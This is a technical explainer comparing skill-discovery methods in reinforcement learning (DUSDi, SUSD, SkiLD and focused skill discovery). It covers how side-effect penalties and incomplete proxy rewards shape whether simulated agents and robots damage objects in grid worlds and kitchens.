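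DUSDi learned faster and reached higher returns than DIAYN in the three environments with several things to control. It also did better than CSD and METRA on most tasks. The comparison with DIAYN in Multi-Particle is not quite even, because Hu and colleagues gave DIAYN 4,096 single-number labels after reasoning that it would hardly converge with nearly ten million. In a fourth environment, a simulated two-legged walker, DUSDi only matched the earlier methods. Hu and colleagues had expected no large gain there because both tasks, running at a set speed and reaching a position, concern only the movement of the body.

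The split label also helps when the task reward is a sum of terms about different variables. If one term concerns only the third agent's station, the high-level policy can use that term to adjust only the label's third component. This made learning in Multi-Particle much faster.

### A component for the plant

The plant in the three-by-three grid is a state variable, so DUSDi would give it its own component of the skill label. If that component has two values, the agent scores highest when it tramples the plant under one value and leaves it intact under the other. DUSDi therefore trains the agent to destroy the plant on command. It also trains the agent to spare the plant on command, which DIAYN does not do in general. The high-level policy later selects the value, and a proxy reward that omits the plant does not favor the one that spares it.

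A designer who knows about the system being controlled can intervene earlier. Hu and colleagues note that it is easy to keep a variable within a chosen range. The designer makes the discriminator assign equal probability to all values of the component outside that range, so the agent receives no reward there. They used this method to keep a mobile robot close to a whiteboard, and it learned various ways of wiping the board that would otherwise have been extremely hard to learn.

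This works for a position because a robot that strays loses the reward it could earn nearby. It works less well for the plant. If the discriminator also gives both values a probability of 1/2 when the plant is dead, the agent no longer earns a reward for trampling it. But the agent earns no reward for keeping the plant alive either, because the discriminator can't infer the component's value from a plant that is always alive.

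### Different objectives for different variables

DUSDi uses DIAYN's reward for each variable, so the reward doesn't depend on the size of a change. This matters more for a robot's position, which can keep changing as long as the robot keeps walking, than for its tilt, which can only vary within a small range. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) therefore let the designer choose an objective for each variable. For ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, they used METRA for position and DIAYN for bounded quantities such as tilt and turning rate.

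Variables with a DIAYN reward keep DUSDi's penalty, with the same weight of 0.1. Variables with a METRA reward have no such penalty, so the position component can influence the robot's heading or height without being directly penalized.

The next table compares five sets of skills trained in simulation, with five seeds each. Spread is the standard deviation of the average states that different skills produce. The last two columns show how often the robot reached the goal and how often its body hit something in a navigation task on rough terrain, with goals up to 15 metres away.

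| Skills | Spread in position | Spread in heading | Reached the goal | Body collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, DIAYN | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% | 0% |
| One label, METRA | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% | 38% |
| Split label, DIAYN for both | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Split label, METRA for both | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% | 59% |
| Split label, METRA for position and DIAYN for heading | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% | 1% |
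| Hand-tuned walking controller | – | – | 87% | 5% |

Only the mixed set has a wide spread in both variables, which navigation needs, although for each variable another set has a wider spread. Its success rate of 80% has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so the small gap between it and the hand-tuned controller is weak evidence that either is better. The low collision rates of the DIAYN sets don't show that they navigate well, because those robots nearly always ran out of time before they reached the goal.

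Components can also require incompatible behaviours, such as standing still and walking forwards. Cathomen and colleagues therefore gave each component a weight, which the policy receives together with the label. The weights vary at random during training, so the agent learns to prioritise the heavily weighted components. With four DIAYN variables, the weighting raised every variable's score. However, each trial counted towards a variable's score in proportion to that variable's weight, so the scores mostly reflect situations in which the variable had priority.

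In a harder test, Cathomen and colleagues divided the ground into four quadrants and gave each quadrant its own component. A robot can only be in one quadrant at a time, so the components always conflict. The weights made no significant difference in this test. They suspect that the weights changed the policy's reward but not the training of the underlying networks, which kept learning from trials in which their variable had almost no weight.

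### Safe posture and forceful pushing

Skill rewards do not account for whether a movement would damage the robot. Cathomen and colleagues added a style factor, a hand-written reward for standing level at a normal height, moving smoothly and touching the ground only with the feet. An operator can raise its weight to make the robot stand quietly or lower it to allow livelier movement. Separate penalties for excessive forces and joint speeds always apply.

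Adding the style factor cut the share of steps in which the robot's thighs made forbidden contact from 4.04% to 0.03%. Forbidden contact also fell from 0.75% to 0.12% for the shanks and from 0.46% to zero for the body. The skills became easier to recognise, with the score rising from 0.27 to 0.68 for position and from 0.56 to 0.72 for heading. This is one of the few cases in skill discovery where a safety measure improved the skills by the method's own standard.

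The skills worked on a real ANYmal without further training. An operator set the components by hand to make the robot walk while pitching its body, or turn while crouching. This was a demonstration, and all measurements come from simulation.

The style factor protects the robot but includes no term for the condition of other objects. When Cathomen and colleagues placed a 10 kg box in the simulation and made its position a state variable, the robot rarely learned to walk up to the box. They then trained a second policy to select among the existing walking skills, rewarding it for moving the box. This policy learned to push the box by ramming it, which they consider unsafe for a real robot. The walking skills came from an environment without a box, so the robot had no gentler way to move one. In a similar experiment with fixed obstacles, the agent explored widely but struggled to avoid them,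 even with a distance sensor. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a reward for avoiding obstacles.

### Distance for every variable

Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, apply a distance reward to every variable. Each component zᵢ is a short vector, and a learned function φᵢ maps the values of variable i to vectors of the same length. The reward for one step is

r = Σᵢ wᵢ (φᵢ(next sᵢ) − φᵢ(sᵢ)) · zᵢ

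A constraint limits how far all the φᵢ together can move in one step. As in CSD, the weight wᵢ grows with how surprising a change is, but SUSD weights each variable separately rather than the transition as a whole. The agent therefore focuses on the variables it has not yet learned to control.

SUSD does not penalise changes to other variables. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah regard DUSDi's independence requirement as too restrictive for environments where variables affect each other. A component for a vase could then either encourage or discourage breaking it. Breaking the vase moves φ in some fixed direction, and the training procedure draws the component's vector symmetrically around zero. In about half of the draws, the vector points roughly along that direction and breaking the vase earns a reward, while in the other half it lowers the reward. As long as breakage is rare, it has a large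 weight in both cases.

The most striking results come from a simulated kitchen with seven variables, including the arm, some butter, a meatball, a pot and a stove. Without any task, the agent ran randomly chosen skills for 10,000 steps, switching every 50. The experimenters counted one point for each step an object spent where one of the later tasks required it. The table shows averages over eight runs.

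| State reached by accident | SUSD | DUSDi | CSD, METRA and LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pot | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meatball in the pot | 58.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot on the stove | 20.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Pot on its target | 13.8 | 0 | 0 |

These skills are a useful starting point for a cooking robot, and SUSD also generally learned the downstream tasks in the kitchen and in Multi-Particle better than the other methods. But the same figures show how much the skills rearrange a kitchen when nobody has asked for anything, which matters to someone who wants objects left where they are. The comparison with DUSDi does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, because SUSD also replaces information with distance and adds the weights. SUSD did worse without the weights, and worse still without both the weights and the split label.

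SUSD also depends on a suitable list of variables. In 2D Gunner, these are the agent, the ammunition and the target. Performance fell both when Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah split the agent into two random parts and when they merged the agent with the ammunition. They explain that the reward adds up separate contributions, so it cannot capture quantities that depend on several variables together if the list divides the state too finely.

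### Rewarding interactions

Many tasks depend on interactions between state variables. A robot can learn to move a hammer and to move a nail without learning to hit the nail with the hammer. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds skills around interactions. Each skill's label has two parts: a graph that specifies which variables should influence which others, and a number that plays the same role as the label in DIAYN. For example, the graph might specify that the hammer should act on the nail, and the number would then distinguish different places to drive the nail in.

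To find out which interactions took place in a step, the agent uses a learned model of the environment. Variable j influenced variable i if knowing j makes the new value of i noticeably easier to predict:

log [ p(next sᵢ | everything) / p(next sᵢ | everything except sⱼ) ] > threshold

Suppose a robot opens a refrigerator. If the model gives the open door a probability of 0.9 with the robot's position as an input and 0.01 without it, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 90 ≈ 4.5, and the graph gets an edge from the robot to the door. Leaving out the milk inside doesn't change the prediction, so the graph gets no edge from the milk to the door.

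The number of possible graphs grows rapidly with the number of variables. With three variables, each can depend on any of the three and on the agent's action, which makes twelve possible edges and 2¹² = 4,096 graphs. With seven variables, there are 56 possible edges and about 7 × 10¹⁶ graphs, most of which could never occur. SkiLD therefore uses only graphs that the agent has already seen as targets. A high-level policy chooses among them and receives a reward of 1/√n when the agent produces a graph for the nth time, so rare interactions bring a larger reward than familiar ones.

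The skill policy earns a reward in a step only if the interactions match the requested graph exactly:

r = 1 + λ · (diversity reward) if the graphs match, and 0 otherwise

SkiLD did better than the other methods on most of the ten downstream tasks in two simulated household environments. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah left SkiLD out of their comparison on the grounds that it only works with small state spaces and few actions.

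Exact matching restrains the agent more than DUSDi's penalty does. If the requested graph only has the robot moving the hammer, a robot that also knocks over a vase gets no reward for that step, whereas DUSDi would deduct at most a tenth. But the robot loses only that step's reward, about 2% of the total for a 50-step skill, and the graph can match again once the broken vase lies still. The collision also adds a new graph that the high-level policy can request. Because that graph is rare, it is worth more than familiar ones, which gives the agent a reason to practise hitting the vase. No term in the reward compares the vase at the end of the skill with the vase at the start.

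## Penalising changes to every other variable

Colaço Carr and colleagues designed focused skill discovery as a modification of VIC, DIAYN or LSD. It applies the existing method's skill reward to the skill's target variables only, and subtracts a penalty for every difference in the other variables between the start and end of the skill.

### What counts as a side effect

A focused skill is an ordinary skill together with a set V of target variables, which must contain at least one variable but not all of them. As in DUSDi, the skill's label has one component per variable, but here the component is zero for every variable outside V. In the three-by-three grid, with its variables for position, resource and plant, (0, 1, 0) could label a skill that fetches the resource, and (3, 0, 0) a skill that walks to a certain cell. A DUSDi label has no zeros, so each component specifies one of the outcomes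 the agent has learned for its variable.

The side effects of a focused skill that starts in state s₀ are the expected number of non-target variables that differ between s₀ and the final state:

Σ P(final state | s₀) × (number of variables outside V that differ from s₀)

The sum runs over all states the skill can end in. If a skill slips onto the plant once in ten runs and otherwise changes only its target, it averages 0.1 side effects per run.

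Here are four ways to fetch the resource, with the resource as the only target variable.

| Route | Moves | Non-target variables changed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the plant, stopping at the resource | 2 | Position, plant | 2 |
| Around the plant, stopping at the resource | 4 | Position | 1 |
| Over the plant and back to the start | 4 | Plant | 1 |
| Around the plant and back to the start | 8 | None | 0 |

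The agent's own position is also a state variable, so a fetching skill has side effects unless it returns the agent to where it started. The skills that Colaço Carr and colleagues trained collect an object and then bring the agent back. The two middle rows tie because the count weights a dead plant the same as an agent two cells from its starting position.

A skill without side effects can still do damage, because changes to its target variable don't count as side effects. If the target variable is a plant, a skill in which the agent tramples the plant and returns to where it started has a side-effect count of zero. The designer therefore protects a variable partly by never making it a target. In the ForageWorld experiments, none of the 16 skills targets a plant.

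The idea of comparing only the two end points comes from planning. In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020) looked for macro-actions (fixed sequences of actions) that change few state variables. Their planner had a simulator but no description of how actions work, and it guided its search by counting the variables that still differed from the goal. This count is a good guide only if actions change few variables at a time. On a simulated suitcase lock with ten dials of two digits each, the correlation between the count and the true distance to the goal was 1.0 when each action turned one dial, but 0.2 when actions turned two dials on average.

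A single turn of a Rubik's cube changes 20 of the simulator's 48 variables, so a useful macro-action scrambles many pieces and then restores all but a few. For this reason, Allen and colleagues count only the variables that differ between the start and end of a macro-action. They wanted to make planning faster. With focused macro-actions, the planner solved every Tower of Hanoi problem instead of 78% of them, and it generated about 6,400 states per problem instead of 78,000. In one other domain, a logistics problem called Depot, the share of solved problems fell from 74% to 60%. Their count ignores temporary changes, which are harmless on a Rubik's cube but may not be in a kitchen.

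### The focused reward

The penalty is a function ℓ that takes the history of a skill's execution and a set of variables to protect, and returns a number that is never negative. Colaço Carr and colleagues require two things of it:

- If any protected variable has a different value at the end than at the start, ℓ is greater than 0.
- If every protected variable has the same value at the end as at the start, ℓ is 0.

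A penalty of any size satisfies these conditions, even a penalty of 0.001 for a skill that sets fire to the kitchen. The second condition rules out penalising a change that the skill has already undone.

The reward for a skill z with target variables V is then

r = Σ rᵢ(z, history of variable i) − ℓ(history, all variables outside V)

where the sum runs over the variables in V, and rᵢ is the original method's skill reward computed from variable i alone. With qᵢ for the discriminator that sees only variable i, the three versions are:

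| Method | Reward for each target variable | States that ℓ compares |
|---|---|---|
| Focused VIC | log qᵢ(z given first and final sᵢ) − log p(z) | First and final |
| Focused DIAYN | log qᵢ(z given current sᵢ) − log p(z) | First and current |
| Focused LSD | (φᵢ(final sᵢ) − φᵢ(first sᵢ)) · z | First and final |

Under ordinary VIC, the agent in the three-by-three grid could gain by trampling the plant, because a dead plant helped the discriminator tell two skills apart. The focused version removes this incentive by giving the discriminator for a fetching skill only the resource variable, so the state of the plant cannot improve its prediction.

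The LSD entry in the table uses the same sign as the original paper by Park and colleagues. Colaço Carr and colleagues reverse the difference in both their preprint and their journal article, writing it as φᵢ(first sᵢ) − φᵢ(final sᵢ), which is probably a slip. The reversal is harmless if the agent also trains φ with the reversed formula, because −φ satisfies the distance constraint whenever φ does, so the agent learns −φ instead. If φ and the policy were trained with opposite signs, the policy would be rewarded for moving in the wrong direction.

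Algorithm 1 in the paper trains focused VIC by repeating these steps:

1. The agent draws a starting state from the environment's initial distribution and a skill z from p(z).
2. It follows the skill's policy until the skill ends.
3. For each target variable, the discriminator learns from the variable's first value, its final value and the matching component of z.
4. The agent computes the focused reward.
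5. It updates the skill's policy to increase that reward.
6. It updates p(z), the probability of drawing each skill.

Suppose the agent draws the fetching skill, walks over the plant, takes the resource and returns. The resource discriminator learns that this skill ends with the resource in hand. The plant was alive at the start and is dead at the end, so the agent subtracts a penalty from the reward, which moves the policy away from that route. Unlike DUSDi's penalty, this one needs no discriminator, because the agent computes it by comparing the start and end states.

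According to the paper's appendix, p(z) stayed uniform throughout training, which contradicts step 6. The original VIC by Gregor and colleagues allows either choice. A uniform distribution seems safer here, because a skill that cannot avoid some penalty is still trained as much as the others.

### Four skills and a cup of coffee

DUSDi also penalises effects on other variables, but it measures them as mutual information. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that this only encourages skills to have the same effect as one another on those variables, rather than no effect. In their example, one state variable gives the position of a robot arm's gripper and another records whether a nearby cup of coffee has fallen over.

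Suppose a gripper has four equally likely skills. Before seeing the cup, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which skill ran. If two of the skills knock the cup over, seeing the cup narrows the choice to two skills and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the skill and the cup's state is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If all four knock it over, seeing the cup doesn't narrow the choice, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

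| Skills that knock the cup over | Mutual information (bits) | Average side effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Two | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0 | 1 |

The information penalty is the same whether all four skills are careful or all four are clumsy, and it is higher when only two are clumsy. An agent with two clumsy skills can therefore reduce the penalty by making one of them careful or by making a third skill clumsy. The second may take less learning if the easiest gripper movements sweep across the table. The side-effect count rises with every clumsy skill, so a penalty based on it always favours careful skills.

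This argument applies only if the cup has no skill component of its own. In the original DUSDi of Hu and colleagues, the cup has one, and that component would receive no reward if the gripper always knocked the cup over, so the full objective discourages damage that is the same under every skill. In the comparison by Colaço Carr and colleagues, the DUSDi skills targeted the same variables as the focused skills, so the plants had no component and the argument applies.

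The problem is more likely when variables are entangled, meaning that changing one tends to change another. In MudWorld, another of the test environments, the agent has to walk through mud to reach a treasure. If one treasure skill collects the treasure and the other leaves it alone, mud on the agent reveals which skill ran. The agent can lower the information penalty by getting muddy even when it leaves the treasure alone. Colaço Carr and colleagues report that DUSDi skills made unnecessary changes of this kind.

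They conclude that an agent cannot maximise a focused skill reward while making unnecessary changes to non-target variables. This holds for changes that add nothing to the skill reward, because avoiding them always raises the total reward. When a change helps the agent control its target, whether it raises the total depends on the size of the penalty.

### The price of a broken object

State variables have different ranges. A plant is alive or dead, while a position can vary by many cells, so adding up raw differences would make position dominate. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead divide each change by the largest change possible for that variable and multiply by a single number λ:

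ℓ = √( Σ (λ × change in variable j / largest possible change in j)² )

The sum runs over the non-target variables, and each contributes between 0 and λ. In the three-by-three grid, opposite corners are √8 ≈ 2.83 cells apart, so an agent that stops at the resource, two cells from its start, receives a penalty of 2/2.83 × λ ≈ 0.71λ. Killing the plant adds a penalty of the full λ. This breaks the tie between the two middle routes in the first table, although the penalty for moving two cells would be different in a larger grid.

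Because of the square root, each further broken object adds less to the penalty, which is λ for one object, 1.41λ for two and 10λ for a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, criticise penalties that are the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, because an agent that has broken one then has no reason to spare the rest. The focused penalty avoids this if each vase is a separate variable. If a single variable counts broken vases from 0 to 100, the penalty is only 0.01λ for the first vase and λ for all hundred. The designer's choice of how to represent the state can thus change the penalty for one vase by a factor of a hundred.

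With 16 equally likely skills, the VIC reward for a single target variable is again at most 2.77. Suppose two position skills end in the same cell and earn 2.08 each. One of them could instead end in a cell that no other skill reaches, but only by knocking over the vase that stands there. The table shows that skill's total reward for different values of λ.

| λ | Share a cell, vase intact | Own cell, vase broken |
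|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.08 | −1.23 |
| 10 | 2.08 | −7.23 |

Breaking the vase gains 0.69, so it increases the total reward only if λ is below 0.69. If λ is above 2.77, a skill that breaks the vase ends with a negative total, which is worse than what it would get if the discriminator assigned every skill equal probability. The paper gives λ for focused VIC and DIAYN as 10 in the main text and 4 in the appendix, both above 2.77. The choice between them matters when the discriminator is badly wrong. If it gives the right skill a probability of only 1/100, the skill gets −1.83, and a broken vase that made the skill fully recognisable would gain 4.61. Breaking the vase would then increase the total reward if λ is 4, but not if it is 10.

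LSD has no such cap because its reward grows with distance. Suppose z has length 1, φ returns the position in cells, and breaking a vase opens a passage that lets the robot get five cells farther. The robot gains 5 and loses λ, which Colaço Carr and colleagues set to 2 for this method, so breaking the vase still increases its total reward. For position skills, λ would have to grow with the size of the environment to give the same protection.

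Focused DIAYN applies the penalty at every step, comparing the current state with the skill's first state. A careful trip to the resource and back takes eight moves, and the agent is away from home after seven of them. The penalties for being away add up to about 4.0λ, whereas the penalty under focused VIC would be zero. An agent that walks over the plant, returns and then waits at home until the eighth step receives a total penalty of about 8.3λ, because the plant is dead at every step. Focused DIAYN therefore penalises early permanent damage very heavily. It penalises damage in the last step no more than focused VIC does, but it also penalises harmless detours.

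### Changes that the comparison misses or misjudges

The VIC form ignores temporary changes, which helps when a skill can't avoid them. An arm has to move its gripper to push a cup, but a focused skill can bring the gripper back afterwards and then has no side effects. But the state variables don't capture all harm. A robot might unplug a freezer to use the socket and plug it in again before the skill ends. If the freezer's plug is a state variable and the temperature of the food isn't, the robot gets no penalty.

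The penalty for each skill is also measured from the state in which that skill starts. If a skill knocks a cup over, the agent is penalised once, and the fallen cup becomes part of the next skill's baseline. Worse, if the next skill sets the cup upright on its way to something else, it receives a penalty of λ. Delayed damage can also be attributed to the wrong skill. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks some steps later. A focused skill could end before the vase breaks, and the next skill would be penalised for the breakage, although the first would still be penalised for moving the vase if its position is a state variable. Some of the skills in this framework have a special action for ending early, so an agent could learn to stop just before the damage occurs.

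Algorithm 1 draws starting states from the environment's initial distribution, but during a task a skill starts wherever the previous one stopped. If that state was rare in training, the agent may have had little practice avoiding side effects from there.

The penalty is the same whether the agent turns a stove on or turns off one that somebody left on. Some tasks also require destructive changes, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for these. Skill discovery has no task reward, only a skill reward of at most 2.77 per target, so at λ = 4 no skill with a single target would learn to break an egg to reach its target. The designer can add the eggs to the skill's target variables, but must anticipate before training that a task will require breaking them.

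The agent is also penalised for changes that it didn't cause. In a sushi restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues simulated, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Compared with the starting state, the eaten dish is a loss, which their agent could prevent by taking the dish off the belt. An agent running a focused skill would have the same incentive if the person ate the dish while the skill was running. If the agent couldn't interfere, the penalty would be the same whatever it did and would not affect what it learned. The incentive also lasts for only one skill, since the next skill starts from a new reference. Colaço Carr and colleagues could not have observed this problem, because only the agent's movements change anything in their environments. Penalties that compare the state with what would have happened without the agent avoid the problem, but they have other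 weaknesses.

Entangled variables can make some penalty unavoidable. In MudWorld, an agent that collects the treasure gets muddy. It can wash only in a puddle, and it leaves muddy tracks on the way there. Suppose there are 30 cells it could dirty and the walk to the puddle dirties three of them. The penalty is then 3/30 × λ = 0.1λ if the agent washes before going home and at least λ if it comes home muddy, so it has a good reason to wash. Without the puddle, the penalty for collecting the treasure would be at least λ, and at λ = 4 the agent would do better to leave it. The λ that protects a vase can therefore also stop the agent from learning a skill that someone wants.

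An unavoidable penalty also reduces the extra penalty for further damage, because the formula takes a square root. If a skill already incurs a penalty of λ for one change, breaking a vase as well raises the total from λ to 1.41λ. At λ = 4, the vase then adds 1.66 instead of 4, and 1.66 is less than the highest possible skill reward. Adding up the variables' penalties without the squares and the root would keep the penalty for each vase at λ and still satisfy both conditions on ℓ.

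## Tests with complete and incomplete task rewards

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested focused skills in three small grid worlds. In each world, the agent first learned 16 skills without a task and then learned to choose among them to earn a task reward. One set of tests used a reward that covered everything the task required, and another used a reward that left out the damage the agent could do along the way.

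### Three grid worlds

FourRooms uses the map on which Sutton and colleagues tested their hallway options and adds four tools for the agent to pick up. The agent holds all four tools in a sixteenth of the states, which it can reach only by passing through every room. ForageWorld, the full version of the three-by-three grid, has two resources to collect and three plants. In MudWorld, the agent has to cross mud to collect a treasure. Once muddy, it dirties the empty cells it walks on until it washes in a puddle.

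| | FourRooms | ForageWorld | MudWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Position, four tools | Position, amounts of two resources, three plants | Position, treasure, whether the agent is muddy, number of muddy cells |
| Skills that target objects | 8 (two per tool) | 4 (two per resource) | 2 (both for the treasure) |
| Skills that target position | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Variables that no skill targets | None | The three plants | Muddiness, number of muddy cells |
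| Longest skill | 40 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| Longest task episode | 320 steps | 60 steps | 60 steps |

The agent moves up, down, left or right, but one move in ten goes in one of the other three directions. If those three are equally likely, each step beside a plant has a 1 in 30 chance of landing on the plant and killing it. A trip with three such steps kills the plant about 10% of the time, and four such trips kill it about a third of the time. To avoid this side effect, a skill has to keep the agent away from the plants where possible.

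All the agents learned by tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, it adjusts the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Colaço Carr and colleagues set α to 0.1 with a gradual decay and the discount factor γ to 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one. The table has a separate entry for every state, which avoids the approximation errors of neural networks but limits the method to small worlds.

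DUSDi skills had the same targets as the focused skills, while ordinary VIC, DIAYN and LSD skills had none. Most of the tuning favoured the ordinary methods. Colaço Carr and colleagues chose the learning rate and discount factor that worked best for ordinary VIC in FourRooms, and tuned each skill reward's settings for its ordinary version. The exception was the limit on skill length, which they based on how long focused skills needed, but they report that a higher limit made little difference. They chose the penalty strength λ in FourRooms, where the agent can't break anything, and kept it for the other two worlds. The later results are more convincing because they didn't tune the penalty to keep the plants alive.

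The trained skills already followed different paths. Focused skills collected an object and returned to their starting point. The DUSDi skills for the resources damaged nearby plants, and those for the treasure did not wash after walking through the mud.

### Coverage in FourRooms

To measure exploration, Colaço Carr and colleagues took a starting state, ran every possible chain of skills of a given length, and recorded the fraction of all states in which at least one chain ended. With 16 skills, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 chains of length four. They plotted this fraction against chain length and calculated the area under the curve, averaged over ten random starting states.

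| Base method | Area, ordinary skills | Area, focused skills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC | 0.35 | 1.86 | 5.3 |
| DIAYN | 0.62 | 1.69 | 2.7 |
| LSD | 0.61 | 1.84 | 3.0 |

The average ratio is 3.67, which the paper's abstract summarises as a factor of three.

Focused skills do better because they combine well. Position alone is enough to tell 16 ordinary VIC skills apart, so the agent has little reason to learn to collect tools. If the agent instead has one reliable skill for each of the four tools and eight position skills that lead to different cells, it can collect any of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of tools and then go to any of the eight cells. Chains of at most five skills can therefore reach 16 × 8 = 128 different final states.

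DUSDi skills covered about as many states as focused skills. (DUSDi only works with methods based on mutual information, so there is no DUSDi version of LSD.) The similar coverage makes sense, because DUSDi also had skills for each tool, and the coverage measure doesn't penalize side effects. A skill that collects a tool adds a new state whether it leaves the agent on the far side of the map or brings it back. FourRooms therefore tests whether skills control their targets, which both methods' skills do, but not whether they avoid changing anything else.

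### Tasks with a complete reward

In the downstream tasks, the agent starts in the top left corner and must finish in the bottom right. In FourRooms, it must bring all four tools. In ForageWorld, it needs two units of each resource and must not have destroyed a plant. In MudWorld, it needs the treasure and must have dirtied fewer than five cells. The agent receives a reward of 1 for meeting all the conditions and 0 otherwise. Colaço Carr and colleagues trained each kind of agent 50 times and plotted learning curves of average performance with 90% confidence intervals. They did not publish a table of final scores, so the comparison here is in words.

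| Skills | FourRooms | ForageWorld | MudWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| DUSDi | About as good as focused | Clearly worse than focused | Failed |
| Focused | Succeeded | Best results | Succeeded |

DUSDi fell behind only where the task required the agent to limit its side effects. Colaço Carr and colleagues retuned its penalty in ForageWorld and MudWorld, but this didn't improve its results. That fits the coffee-cup example, since a stronger mutual information penalty would not make the skills more careful. In ForageWorld, the agents without focused skills also had a slower exploration decay, which gave them more time to find a good combination of skills.

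The ordinary skills fail in FourRooms because the reward is hard to reach, not because of side effects. The agent gets no reward until it has all four tools and is in the right corner, so an agent whose skills mostly take it to different cells may never receive a reward to learn from. An agent with tool skills needs only a short sequence of choices to earn the reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues also ran this task with 8 and 24 skills instead of 16, and the results were similar.

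### Tasks with an incomplete reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues then replaced the complete reward in ForageWorld and MudWorld with a proxy. In ForageWorld, the proxy gives 1 if the agent reaches the corner with all the resources, regardless of how many plants have died. In MudWorld, it gives 1 if the agent reaches the corner clean and with the treasure, regardless of how many cells it has dirtied. They trained the high-level policy on the proxy alone, without changing any settings, and measured the complete reward separately.

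The agents with focused skills earned the complete reward in both worlds with all three base methods, although they had trained only on the proxy reward. For the agents with DUSDi or ordinary skills, the proxy return rose during training but the complete return stayed low.

The ForageWorld proxy omits all three plants, while the MudWorld proxy omits only the number of dirty cells. The MudWorld proxy still requires the agent to be clean at the end, a condition that the paper doesn't mention when it describes the complete reward. This requirement gives the agent a good reason to visit the puddle, so the MudWorld test is narrower and measures whether the agent makes few tracks before it washes.

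The proxy reward also creates different incentives in the two environments. In ForageWorld, discounting slightly favours trampling whenever it shortens the route. If a careful route takes 40 moves and a route over the plants takes 36, the discounted proxy reward is 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68 for the careful route and 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70 for the other. In MudWorld, every extra muddy step delays the reward, so the agent has a weak reason to avoid extra tracks. An agent that chose each move itself might therefore do fairly well on the complete reward by hurrying to the puddle.

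DUSDi's skills had already failed in MudWorld when the high-level policy trained on the complete reward, so the incomplete reward can't be the main reason they failed there again. The agent apparently had no way to do the task with those skills without causing side effects. The same is true of the ordinary skills in both worlds. The comparison is most informative for DUSDi in ForageWorld, where the gap under the complete reward was smaller.

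The complete reward is also a coarse measure of harm. It is either 1 or 0, so an agent that tramples one plant gets the same score as one that tramples all three or one that never moves. Counting the dead plants or dirty cells in each episode would have measured the side effects directly.

### Removing the penalty

To find out how much the penalty contributes, Colaço Carr and colleagues repeated the MudWorld task with different values of λ, using 50 training runs for each. At λ = 0, the agents couldn't accomplish the task. Performance generally improved as λ rose, but declined slightly when λ was very large.

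The λ = 0 condition is probably the most important control in the paper. It removes the side-effect penalty, but each skill still has its own target, and its discriminator still receives only that target. Assigning skills to variables is therefore not enough to prevent side effects, at least in MudWorld. Without the penalty, a treasure skill gets its full reward for picking up the treasure, however much mud it spreads and wherever it stops.

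A very strong penalty may do worse because it discourages the agent from trying for the treasure. Two skills target the treasure. If neither collects it, the discriminator can't tell them apart and each earns at most ln 16 − ln 2 ≈ 2.08. The first skill to start collecting it can raise its reward to 2.77, a gain of 0.69. In the earlier example, where the walk to the puddle dirties 3 of 30 possible cells, the penalty for collecting the treasure carefully is 0.1λ. At λ = 4 the penalty is 0.4, so collecting the treasure is worthwhile, but at λ = 10 it is 1.0, which is more than the gain. Random exploration can still lead one skill to start collecting the treasure. Once it does so regularly, the discriminator associates an uncollected treasure with the other skill, and the first skill would lose a lot of reward by going back to its old behaviour.

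The journal version of Colaço Carr and colleagues' paper still gives two values of λ for focused VIC and DIAYN (10 in the main text, 4 in the appendix), so it is unclear which one the main experiments used. They tried four values, including both of these. Since too strong a penalty reduced performance only slightly, the main findings probably don't depend on which value is correct, but anyone repeating the experiments should try both.

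### A choice among careful skills

The skills can largely determine what happens to the plants before the task reward is introduced, so plants can survive even if the high-level policy is not trained to protect them. In a 60-step episode, an agent that uses three full-length skills chooses one of 16³ = 4,096 sequences. If none of the 16 skills tramples a plant, no sequence does, and training on the proxy can only make the agent better at collecting resources. If every skill that collects a resource also tramples a plant, every sequence that earns the proxy reward with those skills fails the complete one.

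This kind of protection has theoretical support. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Skalse and others showed in 2022 that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the set of possible policies or controlling the optimisation. Focused skills restrict the set of policies, so the agent in ForageWorld has few ways to exploit what the proxy leaves out, even though the proxy remains just as incomplete. Random slips can still push the agent onto a plant, and the proxy doesn't reward it for choosing skills that keep it farther from plants.

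This explanation assumes that the high-level policy can choose only among skills. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, because Colaço Carr and colleagues define the problem using a policy over "actions and skills" but mention only the choice of skills when they describe the experiments. They write that an agent selects at least 8 skills in FourRooms and at least 3 in the other worlds, which is the number of full-length skills that fit into an episode. The appendix also refers to a "skill-selection policy". The agents therefore probably had no access to single moves.

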